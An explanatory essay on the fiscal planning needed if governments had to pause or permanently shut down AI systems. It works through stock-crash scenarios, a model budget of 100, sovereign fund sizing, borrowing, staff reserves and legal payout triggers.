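Britain's fiscal council, the Office for Budget Responsibility, sets out two stock market crash scenarios in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025). In the more severe one, British and world shares fall by 35 per cent in the 2026–27 budget year and recover only partly. Households spend less because they feel poorer, companies postpone investment, and the economy is 0.6 per cent smaller in 2027–28 than in the main forecast. In the milder one, world shares fall just as far, but British shares fall by only 15 per cent.

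| Change from the main forecast, £ billion | 2027–28 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, severe scenario | −27 | −13 |
| Current budget deficit, severe scenario | +26 | +16 |
| Current budget deficit, milder scenario | +15 | +9 |

The *current budget* leaves out investment. Capital gains tax accounts for about half of the lost revenue, because it falls on the profit from selling a share rather than on the whole price. In a later forecast, the Office for Budget Responsibility estimates that a 1 per cent rise in share prices increases the capital gains tax due on financial assets by 2.7 per cent. Suppose an investor paid £63 for a share now worth £100, a gain of £37. If the price rises to £101, the gain grows by 2.7 per cent, to £38. If the price instead falls by 35 per cent, to £65, the gain shrinks to £2 and the tax almost disappears.

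Even so, £27 billion is only about 2 per cent of the revenue that the government expected for 2027–28, and the £26 billion increase in the deficit equals about 1.8 per cent of planned spending. This is reassuring for a country with a broad tax system, but the scenario covers a fall in share prices rather than a shutdown, so AI would still be doing the same work as before the crash.

The crash would also reduce the value of shares held by British public sector pension schemes, a loss most voters would never notice. That fall accounts for £201 billion of a £209 billion increase in the state's net financial liabilities in the first year. The government would not have to find that money immediately, but lenders could see that its finances had worsened.

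The government has not published a separate estimate for AI. In December 2025 a Treasury minister, Lord Livermore, answered a parliamentary question about AI investment by referring to the two scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament's *Capital Investment* (2025).

### The yearly gap

A shutdown would affect a budget in three ways at once:

yearly gap = lost AI-derived revenue + other lost revenue + extra spending

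Revenue from AI would not all stop at once. Taxes on staff pay would fall within weeks, but taxes on the previous year's profits might keep arriving for some time after the systems had stopped.

Other revenue would fall because businesses that relied on AI would produce less. A shop whose ordering system stopped working would pay less tax, and so would its suppliers. In one Office for Budget Responsibility scenario, British unemployment rises to 6.8 per cent, 1.5 points above the office's forecast. Revenue is £21 billion a year lower on average, while welfare spending rises by only £3 billion in the first year. Welfare spending would rise more in countries with more generous benefits, but probably still by less than the fall in revenue.

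The extra spending would go on benefits, on staff and older software to replace AI in public services, and on rescuing companies. Governments can refuse to rescue companies, but they may already have money at risk. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists American measures including direct investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centres and backing for a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to supply Microsoft's data centres. The institute, which campaigns against the industry's power, calls this a bailout that has already started. That overstates the case, since the companies are not failing, but the public could lose money on some of these commitments if the data centres closed.

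Some of the lost revenue might come back. In another British scenario, technology displaces workers and unemployment settles at 5.5 per cent. Total output is unchanged, but the government borrows £9 billion more a year because it pays more in benefits and loses more from taxes on wages and purchases than it gains from taxes on profits. If a country had already lost jobs this way, withdrawing AI might eventually restore some of them and the income tax they generated. But companies would need time to hire and train people, so this would help little in the first months.

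### A budget of 100

Consider a government that spends 100 a year and depends on AI far more than Britain does today:

| Part of the yearly gap | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lost AI-derived revenue | 20 |
| Other revenue lost as output falls | 15 |
| Replacement services, unemployment and rescues | 10 |
| Total | 45 |

The size of the fund it needs depends on how much of the fund's value survives the shutdown:

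fund needed = yearly gap × years to cover ÷ share of its value that the fund keeps

Safe foreign bonds should keep nearly all their value, so 45 is enough to cover one year. A fund of AI-linked shares that lost half its value would have to start at 90. If the government saves 5 a year and earns no return, it needs nine years to build the first fund and eighteen to build the second. The table adds two other possible losses, including the 35 per cent that Norway's oil fund would lose in its own "AI correction" stress test.

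| What the fund holds | Loss in the shutdown | Fund needed | Years of saving 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe foreign bonds | None | 45 | 9 |
| A mix like Norway's | 35 per cent | 69 | 14 |
| AI-linked shares | 50 per cent | 90 | 18 |
| AI-linked shares, worse case | 90 per cent | 450 | 90 |

Bonds earning 1 per cent a year would reach 45 in under nine years. Shares usually earn more, but AI-linked shares would have to return about 17 per cent a year to reach 90 in nine years, and the government would have to be lucky enough to get those returns before the emergency. At a more ordinary return of 3 per cent after inflation, saving 90 would take nearly fifteen years.

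The assumption about output matters almost as much. A loss of 15 is nearly a fifth of all tax revenue not directly tied to AI. That is much worse than the British crash scenario, though Ireland's total tax revenue fell by more after 2007. A loss that large would be plausible only if AI had taken over much of ordinary work. If other revenue fell by 5 and extra spending came to 5, the gap would be 30, and the government could save enough in six years.

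### A pause and a permanent end

If the yearly gap is 45, a six-month pause costs 22.5, or four and a half years of saving. This estimate is probably a little optimistic, because customers may have lost confidence in the systems, some AI companies may have closed, and any rescue would come at the start. In the severe British scenario, the increase in the deficit is still more than 60 per cent of its peak two years later, even though share prices have partly recovered.

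A permanent end is a different problem, because the 20 of AI-derived revenue never returns. Replacing it for ever would take a fund of about 667, as in the first worked example. It could instead use a smaller fund to make the adjustment gradual. Suppose it raises taxes or cuts spending by 4 a year, starting in the second year, while the economy recovers and the other costs fade:

| Year after the shutdown | AI-derived revenue still to replace | Other costs | Total |
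|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| 3 | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 105, which would take 21 years to save at 5 a year. A fund of 45 would run out after the first year, when the government would still be short by 31. It would then have to borrow or make the cuts much faster.

On the day of the order, officials might not know whether the withdrawal was only a pause. They could start drawing on the fund while preparing the first cut of 4, then cancel the cut if the systems were running again within a few months. Waiting for certainty would cost more, because each year without a cut would use up another 4 in that year and in every later year until the adjustment was finished.

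### Can saving keep up with AI?

AI-derived revenue can grow substantially in much less than nine years, as California's recent boom shows. Major technology companies are expected to invest more than $1 trillion in chips, data centres and power for AI, according to DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026). If even part of this investment pays off, a government's dependence on AI could grow faster than its fund.

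Suppose AI-derived revenue is 2 in the first year, then 4, 8, 16 and finally 20, and the government saves a fixed share of it in safe bonds. An emergency comes at the end of the fifth year. The other costs are 25, as before.

| Share of AI-derived revenue saved | Fund after five years | Yearly gap | How long the fund lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45 | No time |
| A quarter | 12.5 | 40 | Almost 4 months |
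| Half | 25 | 35 | Almost 9 months |
| All | 50 | 25 | 2 years |

Saving more builds a larger fund and also shrinks the gap it has to fill, because money that was going into the fund was not paying for schools or hospitals. A government that saves half of the last year's 20 has to replace only the 10 it was spending. The amount saved matters more than the return on the fund or the exact year saving starts.

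However, most of the money arrives late. In the first three years of the example, AI brings in only 14, so even a government that saved all of it would have less than a third of what it would have two years later. The government could save more at first by using ordinary taxes, but that would be hard to justify to voters while AI was still a small part of the economy. It might also be unnecessary, because a shutdown would cost less then.

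### Why not borrow?

Many governments paid for the shutdowns of 2020 without a large fund. Britain, which had no stabilization fund, borrowed roughly 15 per cent of GDP in the 2020–21 budget year to support businesses and pay the wages of people who could not work.

Another advantage of borrowing is that a government pays only if the emergency happens. If it borrowed 45 at 5 per cent, it would then pay 2.25 a year in interest. A government that builds a fund sets aside 5 a year for nine years, whether or not it ever shuts AI down. It still owns that money, so the fund costs it less than this. If it pays 1 percentage point more on its debt than it earns on its safe bonds, it loses 0.45 a year on a fund of 45.

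For a government with low debt and its own currency, borrowing may well be better. It could also use AI-derived revenue to repay debt during the boom, as Russia did with its first oil fund, and borrow again in an emergency if lenders were willing. This avoids the cost of 0.45 and leaves ministers with no fund to spend.

Governments were able to borrow in 2020 with a good deal of help from central banks, which cut interest rates and bought large amounts of government debt. This was safe at first because the recession had reduced demand for most things, which kept inflation low. An earlier report by the Office for Budget Responsibility describes how the pandemic, the energy crisis and the interest rate rises of 2022 pushed British government borrowing to its highest level since the mid-1940s. Borrowing costs had their steepest sustained rise since the 1990s.

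A shutdown of AI might look more like an energy crisis than a pandemic recession. If AI was doing much of the work in accounting, software and customer service, those services would become scarce and expensive. Inflation could rise while the economy shrank. A central bank would then hesitate to cut interest rates or buy government debt, and investors would want higher interest to lend to the government.

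Britain had a mild version of this problem in 2026. Higher energy prices raised inflation and reduced expected growth, and the government's borrowing forecast rose (Hall-Strutt, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing*, 2026). The government's expected margin for meeting its main fiscal rule in 2029–30 fell by more than £8 billion, to £15 billion, because of the Middle East conflict (Investment Week, *Budget 26*, 2026). LBC's *Inflation to surge beyond forecasts as UK economy set for growth slowdown* (2026) linked the smaller margin to a £15 billion jump in debt interest for the current year. The severe market crash in the 2025 scenario would widen the deficit by £16 billion in 2029–30, enough to use up the whole margin.

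None of this stopped Britain from borrowing, and the interest rate on its ten-year bonds fell slightly after the budget. But in Britain, where public spending is 45 per cent of GDP, a gap of 45 would be about 20 per cent of GDP. That is more than Britain borrowed in the worst year of the pandemic, and it would raise debt from 96 to around 116 per cent of GDP.

The case for a fund is therefore strongest for governments that lenders might refuse or charge high interest, and for those that the law prevents from borrowing freely, such as California's. Other governments may want a small fund to cover the first few months, so that they could wait for bond markets to calm down before borrowing the rest.

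### Services that money cannot buy

A fund can pay new caseworkers, but training them takes time. Suppose a benefits office once employed 1,000 people and now has 100, because AI handles the ordinary claims. If the AI is withdrawn, the office needs to hire 900 more. If training takes six months, thousands of families may wait half a year for their money, however large the fund is. Hospitals, tax offices and electricity networks could have similar trouble, and some might by then provide services that people had never provided without AI.

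This seriously limits what a fund of any size can do. Governments would have to pay for spare capacity in advance. The benefits office could keep 300 trained people instead of 100 and have them handle some claims by hand every month. After a shutdown, they could handle the most urgent claims while the office trained more staff. Keeping the extra 200 people would be expensive in every ordinary year, and a finance ministry looking for savings would be tempted to cut them.

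Whether a fund could pay also depends on which AI systems are shut down. If investigators considered only the newest systems dangerous, public services might be able to go back to older ones, but only if the government had kept those in working order, with computers to run them. A fund would be well suited to this kind of cost, since it could pay for the switch within days.

Without staff in reserve, the economy would take longer to recover, so the gap would last longer. A government might therefore do better to spend 1 of the 5 it sets aside each year on staff and working backups, even though saving 45 would then take more than eleven years.

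### Would a buffer encourage deeper reliance?

People with good insurance sometimes take more risks. Similarly, a finance minister with a fund of 45 might feel free to spend more AI-derived revenue on permanent programmes, since the fund would cover them in an emergency. If the AI-derived revenue in the budget rose from 20 to 30 and the other costs stayed the same, the gap would grow from 45 to 55, and the fund would last less than ten months instead of a year.

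Past funds offer limited support for this worry. The cross-country studies generally found slightly steadier spending in countries with stabilization funds, the opposite of what one would expect if funds made governments careless. Norway is a partial exception, because its spending has grown with the value of its fund. None of these governments expected to shut off its own source of revenue, so their experience is only a limited guide to a withdrawal of AI.

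A fund that owned AI companies would create a more direct temptation. CEPR, a left-leaning Washington research centre, argues that an AI wealth fund under President Trump would guarantee corruption and a lack of real concern for public safety. That claim depends heavily on CEPR's view of Trump, but public stakes in AI companies would create a conflict of interest under any president. Holding foreign government bonds avoids this conflict, because they don't pay more when AI companies prosper.

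The government could also make reliance on AI-derived revenue more expensive by requiring the fund to grow whenever the budget began to use more of it. If the target was six months of the estimated gap, the fund would have to grow by half of any additional annual AI-derived revenue spent on public services. The finance ministry would have to find that money before promising the new spending. Ministers could still change the rule, as many governments have done, but they would have to do so openly.

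### Able to stop, but unwilling

Norway could keep its public services running without oil money if its fund held its value. Yet the agreement on its 2026 budget left out the Green Party's demand to end oil production gradually by 2040, according to *Norway government secures budget backing, preventing cabinet fall* (Solsvik and Fouche, 2025). The Greens had an unusually strong position because losing the budget vote would have forced the prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, to call a vote of confidence. He still told parliament that his government wanted to develop the oil industry, not dismantle it.

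A fund could replace lost public revenue, but it would not ease the other pressures to keep an AI industry running. Norway's oil and gas industry provides jobs as well as revenue, and its gas heats homes across Europe. An AI industry would also have workers, customers and shareholders, and allied governments might depend on its systems. Ministers might also fear that a rival country would keep its own systems running.

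The comparison has limits, because Norwegian politicians were discussing a phase-out over fourteen years, not an emergency. Most of the harm from burning Norwegian oil happens gradually and outside Norway. If AI systems threatened to harm the country using them within weeks, its ministers would have a much stronger reason to act. In 2020, the obvious danger of COVID-19 led many governments, including some with high debts and hardly any savings, to close large parts of their economies within days, before they knew how they would pay for it.

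A fund would probably make the most difference when the danger was serious but uncertain. Suppose leaving the AI systems on would cost the country 1,000 if the danger is real, and stopping them would cost 50 in lost output. Without a fund, stopping them would also force sudden budget cuts that cost another 10. A government that compared the expected costs would then stop the systems only if it thought the danger at least 6 per cent likely. A fund that prevented the budget cuts would lower that threshold to 5 per cent.

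That is a small change, because the fund prevents only the extra damage from sudden cuts, not the lost output. The effect on real ministers may be larger, because they would have to announce the cuts in person and nobody could prove afterwards that the danger had existed. A fund would at least remove the argument that the country could not afford the precaution.

### A design that could work

The government would need to start making deposits while AI-derived revenue was still small, and set them as a fixed share of that revenue. It would first have to measure the revenue, so a fiscal council could publish yearly estimates of what taxes on AI-related profits, capital gains and staff shares bring in, and of what a shutdown would cost. Deposits would be harder to skip if they were set aside before ministers wrote the rest of the budget. A government that was borrowing at the same time should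 subtract the new debt when counting its savings.

The government would also have to fund permanent spending, such as teachers' salaries, from taxes that do not depend on AI. It could use the AI revenue it did not save for debt repayment and projects with a clear end, such as a railway line or a new hospital building. Keeping AI revenue out of permanent spending would be the hardest part politically, since voters would see new revenue coming in while existing shortages continued. It would also help the most in a permanent shutdown, when no realistic fund could replace the lost revenue.

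The fund's assets would have to keep their value and be easy to sell. Short-term government bonds and cash are better than long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The fund should spread its assets over several currencies and keep some at home in case a foreign government froze the rest. A fund that had to follow a share index would be unsuitable. The finance professor Karin Thorburn told DW that Norway's fund managers have "almost no room to deviate from the index or actively hedge". Private companies and property would also be a poor choice, though sovereign wealth funds now hold about 24 per cent of their portfolios in such assets. Some private equity funds have recently limited or suspended withdrawals because they were short of cash.

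Finally, the law would have to define when the fund can pay out. A fall in AI share prices should not be enough, or the fund might be empty before an emergency. Payments could start automatically when a safety authority ordered the shutdown of systems above a certain size. The law should also cover orders by foreign governments, because Ireland could lose much of its AI-derived revenue through a US order.

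Automatic payments would avoid the problem in Alaska, where a minority can block use of the budget reserve. They would need limits, so that a government short of money could not declare an AI emergency to use the fund. The safety authority should gain nothing from the payments, and each month's payment should not exceed the fiscal council's estimate of the loss. After three months, parliament could vote on whether to continue, and the same vote could include the first cuts or tax rises for a permanent shutdown.

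A reasonable first target would be enough to cover six months of the gap. On the fast-growth path, a government that saved half of its AI-derived revenue would have 15 in the fund after four years. If AI were withdrawn then, the government would need to replace 33 a year, so the fund would last a little over five months.
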